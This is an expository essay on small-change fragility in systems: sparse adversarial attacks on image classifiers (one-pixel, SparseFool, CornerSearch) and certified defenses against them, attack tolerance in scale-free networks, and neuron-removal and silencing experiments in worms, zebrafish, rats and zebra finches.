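A random change is an inefficient way to reach a boundary, because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, show that when the boundary is nearly flat and the input has n dimensions, a change in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the smallest change that crosses the boundary. They also show that an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest one.

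The prediction was very accurate for four image classifiers. With m as small as one hundredth of n, the average length was 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Searching just 1 percent of the dimensions therefore produces a break only about ten times as long as the smallest, even though tiny random changes rarely produce one.

A gradient makes the search much faster. It gives, for each input value, the effect on the output of changing that value slightly. In the random networks studied in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a single step along the gradient produces an error at close to the smallest possible distance.

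When the changes are removals of parts, we can count the options and measure in bits how specific a choice is. Picking one unit out of a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, the information in 20 yes-or-no answers. Picking five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, as in the arithmetic experiment, takes about 43 bits. A choice that takes many bits to specify can still be quick to find if a gradient or a ranking identifies the right parts.

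We can learn little about the typical effect of removing a unit from the most damaging removal in a million. Suppose that removing a unit changes a model's logit margin by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among a million units, the most damaging removal would lower the margin by about 4.9. If the margin started at 4, only about 32 of the million units would break the behavior when removed individually.

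Searching can also make a harmless removal look damaging. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves that the information used in choosing which result to report sets an upper limit on the bias the choice introduces. More selective searches therefore leave room for more bias. As an extreme example, suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly whichever unit is missing. An experimenter removes each of a million units in turn and tests the model on 100 new questions each time. By chance alone, the worst score would be about 59 percent. If the experimenter retested that removal on new questions, the score would probably be around 80 percent. A break found by searching therefore needs to be confirmed on data not used in the search.

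### Random changes of the same size

To learn whether a break is typical, an experimenter needs to try random changes of the same size. Consider again the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and a boundary 0.23 away. A change of length 0.23 in exactly the right direction reaches the boundary. Random changes do much less:

| Length of random change | Share that cause an error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.23 | Practically none |
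| 3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 5.54 | 1 in 100 |
| 12.9 | 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 |

A change of length 0.23 broke the classifier, but the first row of the table shows that the direction of the change mattered. The later rows show how much random change the classifier can take. Without these results, we might call the classifier extremely fragile.

Suppose two models each have a million units, and in each a search finds one unit whose removal stops a behavior. An experimenter then removes 1,000 random units from each model, one at a time. None of these removals stops the behavior in the first model, but 500 do in the second. Removing a single unit can stop the behavior in either model, but the second is far more fragile on average.

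If none of the 1,000 random removals in a control breaks the behavior, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of units would break it if removed. In a model with a million units, that still allows for nearly 3,000 such units.

The control must also match the chosen change in size, not just in the number of weights changed. Setting a weight of 2 to zero and setting a weight of 0.02 to zero each change one weight, but the first change is 100 times as large. If zeroing the larger weight breaks the behavior, comparing it with randomly chosen small weights can't show whether its position or its size was responsible. Zeroing other weights of about 2 would help to separate the two explanations.

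### Random failure and targeted attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, made this comparison in two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was a scale-free network, in which most nodes have only a few links and a small number of hubs have very many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

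Removing a random 5 percent of nodes from the scale-free network left the average path length unchanged, but removing the most connected 5 percent doubled it. In the more even network, paths lengthened gradually, and the order of removal made little difference. A 6,209-node map of the Internet behaved like the scale-free network. Removing a random 2.5 percent of its nodes did not change the average path length, while removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it.

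Which network is more robust depends on how its nodes are removed. Under targeted attack, the scale-free network broke into small fragments once about 18 percent of its nodes were gone, while the even network lasted until about 28 percent. Under random failure, the even network broke up at about the same point as before, but the scale-free network kept one large connected cluster and lost other nodes a few at a time. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues found the same contrast in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, using a different measure of how well a network connects its nodes.

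The random and targeted removals took out the same number of nodes but not the same number of links. Albert and colleagues' formula for the distribution of links in their scale-free network implies that the most connected fraction f of nodes has a share √f of all link ends. The top 5 percent therefore has about 22 percent of them, compared with about 5 percent for a random group of the same size. This is a large part of why attacks on hubs do so much damage. The difference in damage between targeted and random removals would be smaller if their size were measured by the number of links destroyed.

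The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied a more general kind of robust yet fragile system, which tolerates some disturbances very well but is highly sensitive to others. They named the idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives two examples. Internet servers cope with large swings in traffic but are vulnerable to software bugs. A complex organism can survive big changes in its environment but may die if a toxin or a microbe damages the mechanism that regulates its response to them. That mechanism is part of what makes the organism robust, so the fact that a small injury to it can kill the organism doesn't mean that the organism is simple or badly built.

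## Image classifiers fooled by a few pixels

The attackers in the previous section could alter every pixel, as long as the whole change was small. In a sparse attack, the attacker may alter only a few pixels but can give them any color. Some of the best-known cases of a small change breaking a machine learning model's behavior come from sparse attacks.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fool classifiers by changing a single pixel. They did not use a network's weights or gradients, only the probability it gave to each label. Their search method, differential evolution, loosely imitates natural selection:

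1. Create 400 random candidates. Each is a list of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.
2. Apply each candidate to the image and run the network, to see how probable the attacker's chosen wrong label becomes.
3. Create 400 new candidates, each by combining three old ones.
4. Pair every new candidate with an old one and keep the better of the two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the wrong label becomes probable enough.

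Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 64 to 73 percent of a sample of CIFAR-10 images. Producing an altered image took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 runs of the network. But the images came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the data-science website Kaggle, in which some pictures are blurred or rotated, or already contain bad pixels. The sample also included images that the networks got wrong before any change. On the original test set, counting only images that the networks had labeled correctly, the success rate was 23 to 35 percent, though the search was also smaller. On ImageNet, one network failed on 16 percent. So for most ordinary images, Su and colleagues found no single-pixel change that fooled the network.

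They also tried random pixels in random colors on the Kaggle images, with the same number of queries. This fooled two of the networks on 50 and 42 percent of images, so damaging pixels must have been common for those networks. It fooled the third, VGG16, on only 16 percent, compared with 64 percent for the evolutionary search. VGG16 had already misclassified about 15 percent of the Kaggle images, so the random pixels may have had almost no effect on it.

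Changing only one pixel can still move an image a large Euclidean distance. The successful changes moved each of the pixel's color values by about half of its full range. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a distance of at least 0.8, about five times the distance at which Ford and colleagues found an error near their CIFAR-10 example.

### Flat boundaries and extreme colors

An attacker who can use gradients needs far fewer queries. To cross a linear classifier's boundary by changing as few color values as possible, the attacker pushes the value with the largest weight as far as it will go, then the value with the next largest weight, and so on.

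Suppose that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have equal weight and the boundary is 0.23 away, as in the earlier example. Changing one value by its full range moves the image 1/√3072, or 0.018, toward the boundary, so 13 such changes are enough to cross it. Each pixel has three values, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer with only five pixels, even though no pixel matters more than any other, provided that their values can move far enough in the right direction. When the weights are unequal, even fewer pixels may be enough.

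Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, extended this approach to neural networks, whose boundaries tend to be nearly flat close to an image. Their attack works as follows:

1. Find a nearby point on the boundary, using an older attack that alters every pixel.
2. Use the gradient at that point to work out which way the boundary faces, and treat it as flat.
3. Change the color value that counts most in that direction, up to the limit of what an image can contain, and continue with the next value until the image reaches the supposed boundary.
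4. If the network still gives the original label, the boundary must have curved away, so start again from the altered image.

A version of SparseFool without the limit in step 3 fooled a network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037 percent of the pixels, but some of the new colors were impossible. Moving these to the nearest possible color cut the success rate to 13 percent. With the limit, SparseFool succeeded on every ImageNet image by changing about 0.2 percent of the pixels. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to their extremes fooled the same networks on only 10 to 18 percent of images.

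Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, went back to searching without gradients. Their CornerSearch attack first tries changing each pixel to each of eight colors, with red, green and blue either fully on or fully off. That takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. If none of these changes fools the network, the attack ranks them by how far they moved the scores. It then tries random pairs drawn mostly from the top of the ranking, then sets of three, and so on up to 50 pixels.

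The table compares the three attacks on ordinarily trained networks. CornerSearch's query limit follows from its settings, which allow 10,000 combinations for each number of pixels.

| Attack | Pixels changed on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Queries per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel attack | 1 | 23–35% | Up to about 15,000 |
| SparseFool | Median of 11 to 13 | 100% | About 100 times fewer than the one-pixel attack |
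| CornerSearch | Median of 2 | 99.6% | Up to about 498,000 |

SparseFool changes more pixels because it minimizes the total size of the changes, which is much easier than minimizing their number, and because it relies on the decision boundary being flat. When Croce and Hein ran it on the same network as CornerSearch, it changed a median of 12 pixels, while CornerSearch changed two. Treating SparseFool's result as the smallest break would have overestimated that network's robustness sixfold.

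### Attacks and defenses in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers looked for better ways to use gradients. *σ-zero* (2024), for example, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can reduce. Researchers now usually fix the number of pixels an attack may change and measure how many images the network still classifies correctly. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two gradient attacks with a random search and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of the three succeeds.

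*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two approaches in a single attack. The attack starts with a random set of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to add, which to drop and what color to use. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if it brought the image closer to being misclassified.

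Damaging sets of pixels can be extremely rare and still be easy to find if the attacker keeps only real improvements. In a simplified model from the same work, an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attacker. The attacker can change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of them to be helpful. A random set of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries, but an attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time, keeping the swaps that help, needs about 300 steps.

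An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 6 percent of images correctly when the new attack could change five pixels, and 0.1 percent when it could change ten. On ImageNet, when the attack could change 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels, 3.3 percent of images were still labeled correctly. The older three-part test was slightly more effective there, leaving 2.6 percent correctly labeled.

The main defense is adversarial training on images with a few altered pixels. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 comparison was trained this way. With 20 pixels changed, it labeled 61.3 percent of images correctly under sparse-AutoAttack and 58.0 percent under the new attack. It labeled only 56.3 percent correctly in both tests.

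Such training takes a lot of computation because each altered image takes many steps to make. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied training that uses only one step. One network trained this way correctly classified about 90 percent of images altered by the one-step attack, but only 78 percent of unaltered images. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to zero. Weakening the one-step changes did not expose the problem, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack had been choosing the wrong pixels. The network had learned to handle those particular changes without becoming robust to others. They narrowed the gap with full training by using labels that assign less than full certainty to one class and a training objective that balances clean and altered images.

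Even a strong attack can overstate a classifier's robustness if the classifier was trained against it. With 20 pixels to change, each of the two gradient attacks in sparse-AutoAttack left one classifier trained this way with about 75 percent accuracy, while the random search left it with 35 percent. The classifier's gradients had come to point away from the damaging pixels, so a researcher who ran only the gradient attacks would have reported about twice its actual robustness.

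### Robustness under a different measure

Adversarial training usually guards against small changes to every pixel but gives limited protection against large changes to a few. Croce and Hein trained classifiers in several ways and ran four sparse attacks on each. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier still labeled correctly under the most damaging attack.

| Changes used in training | MNIST digits, 15 pixels changed | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels changed |
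| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Changes of limited Euclidean length | 34.0 | 13.8 |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 39.8 | 46.0 |

Training digit classifiers against small changes to every pixel made them easier to fool with changes to a few pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, cite a similar result, in which an attack had to change a median of nine pixels to fool an ordinary digit classifier but only four to fool one trained this way. A likely reason is that the rounding toward black or white mentioned earlier doesn't protect against large changes to individual pixels.

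Rounding would also make gradients less useful, which may explain why two attacks on the same digit classifier had such different results. SparseFool, which uses gradients, left the classifier with 96 percent accuracy, while CornerSearch reduced it to zero.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* covers nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against small changes or changes of limited length. Altering 20 pixels reduced their accuracy to between 3 and 12 percent. Altering five pixels reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 6 percent, so the training gave modest protection, roughly quadrupling the number of pixels needed for similar damage.

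The ranking can also reverse. When Croce and Hein allowed changes to 100 pixels but required each change to be subtle, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on large changes to a few pixels kept 34.6 percent accuracy, while the one trained on changes of limited length kept 53.2 percent. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) makes the same general point, that a network can be vulnerable to the usual attacks but not to one-pixel attacks, or the other way round.

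These differences depend on more than how much an image changes. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 often allows each color value to change by up to 8/255. Changing every value by that much produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, while turning one black pixel white produces one of 1.73. Although the lengths are almost equal, a classifier trained to withstand the first change has not been trained on the second.

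### Guarantees from voting

The accuracies so far are not guaranteed, since a better attack could lower them. Levine and Feizi built a classifier for which a lower bound can be proved on the number of pixels an attacker must change to change its label. It repeatedly keeps a small random selection of an image's pixels, blanks out the rest and has a network label what remains, then returns the most common label. An altered pixel can affect only the labels from selections that include it.

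Suppose an image has ten pixels and the classifier casts one vote for each pair of pixels. There are 45 pairs, and each pixel appears in nine. If 36 pairs give the label "cat", an attacker who changes one pixel can switch at most nine votes. "Cat" still has at least 27 of the 45 votes, so no change to a single pixel can alter the result. An attacker who changes two pixels can switch up to 17 votes, which could leave "cat" with only 19, so the guarantee does not extend to two pixels.

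In general, if an image has d pixels and each vote uses k of them, changing ρ pixels can affect at most this fraction of the votes:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The winning label is safe if its share of the votes exceeds one half by more than Δ. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, with 45 pixels used in each vote, changing eight pixels can affect about 38 percent of the votes, so the right label needs about 88 percent to be safe. Real images have too many pixel combinations to count, so Levine and Feizi estimated the share from 10,000 random selections, and their guarantees therefore hold with 95 percent confidence.

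On MNIST, the median guarantee was eight pixels, and the best attack they tried needed a median of 31. The method costs some accuracy on unaltered images:

| Images | Median guarantee in pixels | Accuracy with voting | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 8 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 16 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Other researchers try to prove robustness for an ordinary network without voting. This is difficult because an attacker can choose five pixels from an image of a digit in about 2.4 trillion ways, even before choosing their new values. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) sped up an exact verifier by calculating more tightly how much a few pixels can change a sum inside the network. If the three most influential pixels can change the sum by 3, 2 and 1,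 any two pixels can change it by at most 5. A cruder method doubles the largest effect and gets 6. On the verifier's hardest tests, which used fairly small networks, the tighter calculation made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast.

### A simple classifier that is hard to break

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, obtained stronger guarantees from a much simpler classifier, Box-NN. It stores labeled boxes, each with a range of allowed values for every pixel. To classify an image, it counts how many pixels fall outside each box's ranges and returns the label of the box with the fewest such pixels.

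Changing one pixel changes each of these counts by at most one. Suppose an image has ten pixels outside the nearest box, which is labeled "3", and 37 outside the nearest box with any other label. An attacker who changes 13 pixels can at worst raise the first count to 23 and lower the second to 24, so the answer is still "3". In general, the label cannot change if the number of pixels the attacker changes is less than half the difference between the two counts.

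Box-NN's median guarantee on MNIST was 13 pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's method and 12 for the best of the later voting methods. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it was 22 pixels, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's. These guarantees are certain because Box-NN doesn't use random sampling. The tradeoff is lower accuracy when the attacker can change few pixels or none, and Pal and colleagues found Box-NN hard to train on more complicated images.

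They also prove that if nearly all the images of each class lie in small regions that are far enough apart, measured by the number of pixels that differ, then there must be a classifier that is robust to changes in a few pixels. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't make this kind of fragility inevitable, though whether photographs meet the condition is an empirical question.

Box-NN is strong evidence that a fragile classifier need not be computationally simple. It only counts the pixels that fall outside certain ranges. A deep network does far more computation to recognize the same digit, but an attacker can typically fool it by changing seven to nine pixels.

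### Brittle features and unrealistic images

Researchers disagree about what adversarial errors show. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make these errors because they have learned patterns that do help to predict the right label. Some of these patterns, such as the shape of an ear, survive small changes to the image. Others are too faint for people to notice, and an attacker can easily reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the patterns that survive.

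"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool an image classifier contain patterns found in real photographs. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the result might look like a picture of a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The visible contents of the training images didn't help predict their labels, so the network must have learned from the alterations. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labeled object.

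In a harder version of the experiment, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one, so the visible contents consistently indicated the wrong label. The new network still classified 44 percent of ordinary photographs correctly.

This is convincing evidence that some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but it doesn't show that all of them do. In a reply called *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about real photographs.

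The experiment also used slight changes to whole images, so its relevance to attacks on a few pixels is less clear. Modas and colleagues report that when SparseFool made a network mistake a bird for a plane, the altered pixels sometimes resembled parts of a plane, and pixels that produced the label "deer" sometimes resembled antlers. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of impressions from selected pictures. Images altered to fool one ImageNet network fooled another only 8 to 28 percent of the time, so most of the changes probably depended on quirks of a particular network.

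Kindermans and Staats found 90 percent fewer adversarial errors when they confined attacks to realistic images. This suggests that most adversarial errors involve images a camera would be unlikely to produce, and it fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that networks confidently label a vast range of images that look like nothing. However, restricting an attacker in almost any way makes errors harder to find. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can use only a random 1 percent of the available directions needs a change about ten times as large. A fair test of whether realism matters would compare the restriction to realistic images with an equally tight restriction unrelated to realism.

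The two accounts are compatible. A faint pattern could be a reliable sign of a cat in photographs because it rarely occurs in photographs without one. An attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of a dog, producing an image unlike any in the network's training data. If this is right, the network's mistake shows which evidence it relies on, but not whether it processes that evidence in a simple or an elaborate way.

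### Sensitivity in monkeys and people

Small changes to an image can also alter the responses of visual neurons in the brain, so a classifier's sensitivity to them does not prove that its recognition is shallow. In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so they used an artificial network to predict the neurons' responses and calculate which small changes to an image should alter them the most. They then showed the monkeys the altered images. The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained artificial networks.

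The real neurons may be even more sensitive, because the predictions were imperfect and a better model might have found more disruptive changes. But a monkey uses many neurons to recognize an object, so a large effect on some of them doesn't mean the monkey would mistake a dog for a cat.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images to fool many networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People mislabeled these images more often than images with the same changes added upside down. The flipped changes disturbed the image just as much, so the extra errors came from the pattern of the changes and not just from added noise.

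Adversarial changes can influence people's judgments even when viewing time isn't limited. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues let people look at two altered copies of a picture for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. People chose the copy altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no color value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, far weaker than the confident errors such changes can cause in networks.

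Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found much larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, also from 2023. Small changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected how people categorized images, but equally small changes designed with adversarially trained networks often disrupted people's answers and could push them toward a category the experimenters had chosen. Human vision had seemed stable against changes of this size partly because researchers had been using ordinary networks to search for disruptive ones.

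A small, carefully chosen change can alter the output of a sophisticated system, as these experiments show for human vision. Finding such a change for an image classifier is therefore not enough to conclude that the classifier is shallow.

People and classifiers still differ greatly in their sensitivity to a few pixels. The experiments on monkeys and people all spread their changes across the image. As Pal and colleagues point out, people seem to have no trouble recognizing a picture with a few corrupted pixels, whereas changing ten defeats an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on almost every image. That classifier is fragile to this kind of change, but the specially trained classifier that kept 56 percent accuracy with 20 altered pixels has the same 18-layer design. The two networks perform equally long computations, and the large difference in their robustness came from how researchers trained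 them.

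## Removing or silencing neurons in animals

Neuroscientists often remove or silence part of an animal's nervous system and record which behaviors stop. Sparse attacks, by contrast, change only a classifier's input, and the classifiers in the previous section had fixed weights. An animal can adapt to damage, so the outcome may depend on how the experimenters remove the part and how long they wait before testing the animal.

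### A worm's feeding neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* eats bacteria with its pharynx, a muscular tube with 20 neurons of its own, of 14 types. It makes two movements. Pumping, a rhythmic contraction, draws bacteria in. Peristalsis, a wave of contraction, carries them along the narrow isthmus to a grinder that crushes them.

Avery and Horvitz (1989), in *Pharyngeal pumping continues after laser killing of the pharyngeal nervous system*, used a laser to kill chosen neurons. When they removed one type at a time, only two types mattered much. Worms without the two MC neurons pumped slowly and took three days instead of two to become adults. Worms without the single M4 neuron kept pumping, but the back half of the isthmus stayed shut. Bacteria piled up in front of it, the grinder kept moving with no bacteria in it, and the larvae stopped growing.

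Removing any one of the other twelve types had no visible effect. But two worms that lost eleven of those types at once pumped and grew slowly. Either some of these neurons compensated for the loss of others, or each contributed too little to notice. Even worms that lost all 20 neurons kept pumping.

Avery and Horvitz concluded that M4 is both necessary and sufficient for peristalsis in the isthmus. Worms that kept M4 but lost every other pharyngeal neuron survived and reproduced, though they were starved and developed slowly. Peristalsis therefore fails without M4 and, among the pharynx's own neurons, is localized there. Removing M4 alone could show only that peristalsis fails without it.

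*PHA-4/FoxA controls the function of pharyngeal and extrapharyngeal enteric neurons* (2025) reports that worms whose pharyngeal neurons lost a gene-regulating protein stopped growing at the first larval stage and looked starved, like worms without M4. The genetic change also affected several other neurons, so it targeted M4 less precisely than the laser did.

Pumping still needs some signal from the nervous system, so its survival does not show that the muscle pumps by itself, as a heart does. In *Pharyngeal pumping in Caenorhabditis elegans depends on tonic and phasic signaling*, Trojanowski, Raizen and Fang-Yen (2016) engineered worms in which histamine switches off every neuron. They put more than 80 of these worms on a gel containing histamine, and after 15 minutes pumping had stopped completely. They infer that neurons outside the pharynx can supply the signal.

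Another possible explanation is that worms without pharyngeal neurons had days to adapt, while the worms on histamine had only minutes. Two earlier results count against this. Pumping continues when researchers suddenly silence only the pharyngeal neurons that normally excite it. And pumping stops in mutants that cannot release acetylcholine, the chemical those neurons signal with, even though these worms have had their whole lives to adapt.

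Other behaviors in the worm stop only when two kinds of neuron are missing. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2020) describes an older experiment in which worms could still move backward after losing either the AVA or the AVD neurons, but not after losing both. In the terms used earlier, AVA and AVD together form a minimal cut set.

To look for more such combinations, Towlson and Barabási simulated removing neurons from the worm's wiring diagram. They calculated how many muscles the touch-sensing neurons could still control independently after each removal. Removing any one of 20 neurons reduced this control. Among the roughly 33,400 pairs of individually harmless neurons, only 57 reduced it, not counting one pair that supplied all the input. Of about 3.6 million triples, 46 reduced control in a way that no smaller removal explained. If these predictions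 are right, backups of this kind are rare in the worm's response to touch. But the predicted losses are small, at most one of 89 controllable muscles per neuron removed, and they come from the wiring diagram rather than from living worms.

### The largest neuron in a fish

Fish have two Mauthner cells, the largest neurons known in any vertebrate brain. When a sudden sound or vibration triggers one, the cell sends a single impulse down its axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output. The axon is thick, so the impulse travels fast. The muscles on one side of the body contract almost simultaneously, and the fish bends into a C and darts away.

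Experimenters had destroyed these cells many times, and the fish still made some fast escapes. *The archerfish predictive C-start* cites eight papers with this result, which suggested that smaller neurons could do the same job.

Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, found a flaw in the earlier experiments. Killing the body of a Mauthner cell can leave its axon alive for a long time, and the axon can still trigger fast escapes. They killed the cell bodies in zebrafish larvae with a laser, then tracked both the decaying axon and the behavior of each larva. Fast escapes continued, though less often, until the part of the axon nearest the cell body was gone, and then stopped completely. That part took at least 20 hours longer to disappear in some larvae than in others, so the time since the laser treatment can't explain the loss of fast escapes.

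To check that they had not simply injured the fish, Hecker and colleagues destroyed the cell on only one side in five larvae. These larvae escaped as quickly and as often as untreated fish when they could use the remaining cell, but more slowly and less often when they needed the missing one. The same was true of 13 adult fish that had lost one cell as larvae about five months earlier, so the nervous system had not made up for the loss.

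Without their Mauthner cells, the fish could still escape in a different way. *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* distinguishes fast escapes, which begin within 12 milliseconds of the stimulus, from delayed ones, which begin after 16 to 50 milliseconds. Smaller neurons drive the delayed escapes, which are less vigorous and more variable. So whether escape survives the loss of the Mauthner cells depends on whether we count all escapes or only fast ones.

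Hecker and colleagues put a damselfly nymph, a natural predator, in each of 11 tanks with four fish larvae without Mauthner cells and four ordinary larvae. After seven hours, the nymphs had caught significantly more larvae without Mauthner cells than ordinary larvae. Destroying two neurons in another part of the brain had no such effect.

Earlier researchers had mistaken an incomplete removal for a complete one, so they underestimated how much the behavior depended on one cell. The later result doesn't mean that escaping is a crude behavior. Sending the command through one thick axon makes the response fast, but it may also make the behavior depend on that axon.

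### When silencing does more harm than destruction

Destroying a brain area sometimes disrupts a behavior less than briefly silencing that area does. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to perform a precisely timed sequence of movements, then destroyed their motor cortex, a region long associated with learning and carrying out skilled movements. On the first day of testing after surgery, each rat performed the sequence as before, with its own particular movements.

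Rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn such sequences. Ölveczky (2015), a member of the team, reports that this comparison used 15 intact rats and 11 without motor cortex. An experimenter who tested only trained rats might have wrongly concluded that motor cortex had nothing to do with the skill.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues silenced motor cortex in five rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They injected a tiny amount of muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into the side that controls the preferred paw. The rats' timing and paw movements became much worse, even though the drug affected far less tissue than the surgery had removed. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days afterward the rat performed the skill normally.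 Activating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats.

Otchy and colleagues then looked for the cause in zebra finches, because researchers know the circuits for birdsong much better. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When they destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds began singing again two days later, and their songs sounded the same as before. When they silenced Nif with the drug muscimol in five other birds, the songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the breakdown.

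Finches usually don't sing for a day or two after surgery, so a temporary problem with their song could go unnoticed. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes that could destroy Nif on one side while recording from HVC in a freely moving bird. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed most of Nif in four. HVC's background activity dropped sharply, then regained about 63 percent of the loss in 3.4 hours. The birds began singing again after about 1.3 hours, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. By the second day, their songs were back to normal and HVC's activity during song had recovered its old pattern. By the third day, any remaining difference in that activity was no larger than the normal drift in such recordings.

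Otchy and colleagues reproduced this in a computer model of HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. When they removed the input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the activity slowed or died out partway along the chain. They then let each neuron adjust its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, and the chain worked again. In the model, Nif's signals kept HVC excitable, but HVC could generate the song without them once it had readjusted.

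This explains how silencing and destruction can give opposite results even when both experiments are sound. A drug that wears off within hours tests HVC before it has readjusted, while surgery tests it afterward. The evidence for this is strong in the finches but indirect in the rats, because Otchy and colleagues did not know which circuits downstream of motor cortex produced the rats' skill.

A sudden disturbance of Nif's signals does not always disrupt song. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that stimulating the endings of Nif neurons in HVC with 200-millisecond flashes of light while four birds sang did not significantly change the accuracy of their song. The sample was small and the disturbance was much briefer than that from a dose of muscimol, so this result need not conflict with the muscimol result.

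The role of motor cortex in other skills is less settled. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reported that animals trained to reach for a food pellet could neither start nor complete the movement normally while researchers silenced their cortex with light. The sudden silencing may have disturbed other areas, as it did in the finches. The task also differs, because reaching requires guiding the paw to a precise location, while the lever task mainly requires timing. One of Kawai and colleagues' rats made precise movements to the lever, and its performance fell significantly after it lost motor cortex.

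In a more selective test, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced only the motor cortex neurons that send signals to the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. This prevented rats from learning the lever skill but had no effect on rats that already knew it. Silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum disrupted the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. These results support the view that motor cortex helps train deeper circuits, which can then perform the skill without motor cortex.

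### What recovery can reveal

Neuroscientists also distinguish instructive brain areas, which are like a radio's tuner, from permissive ones, which are like its fuse. Nif seems to be permissive for song. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) discusses the proposal that recovery after permanent damage is a hallmark of a permissive area, but points out that an animal may also recover from losing an instructive area by using other circuits or relying on different cues.

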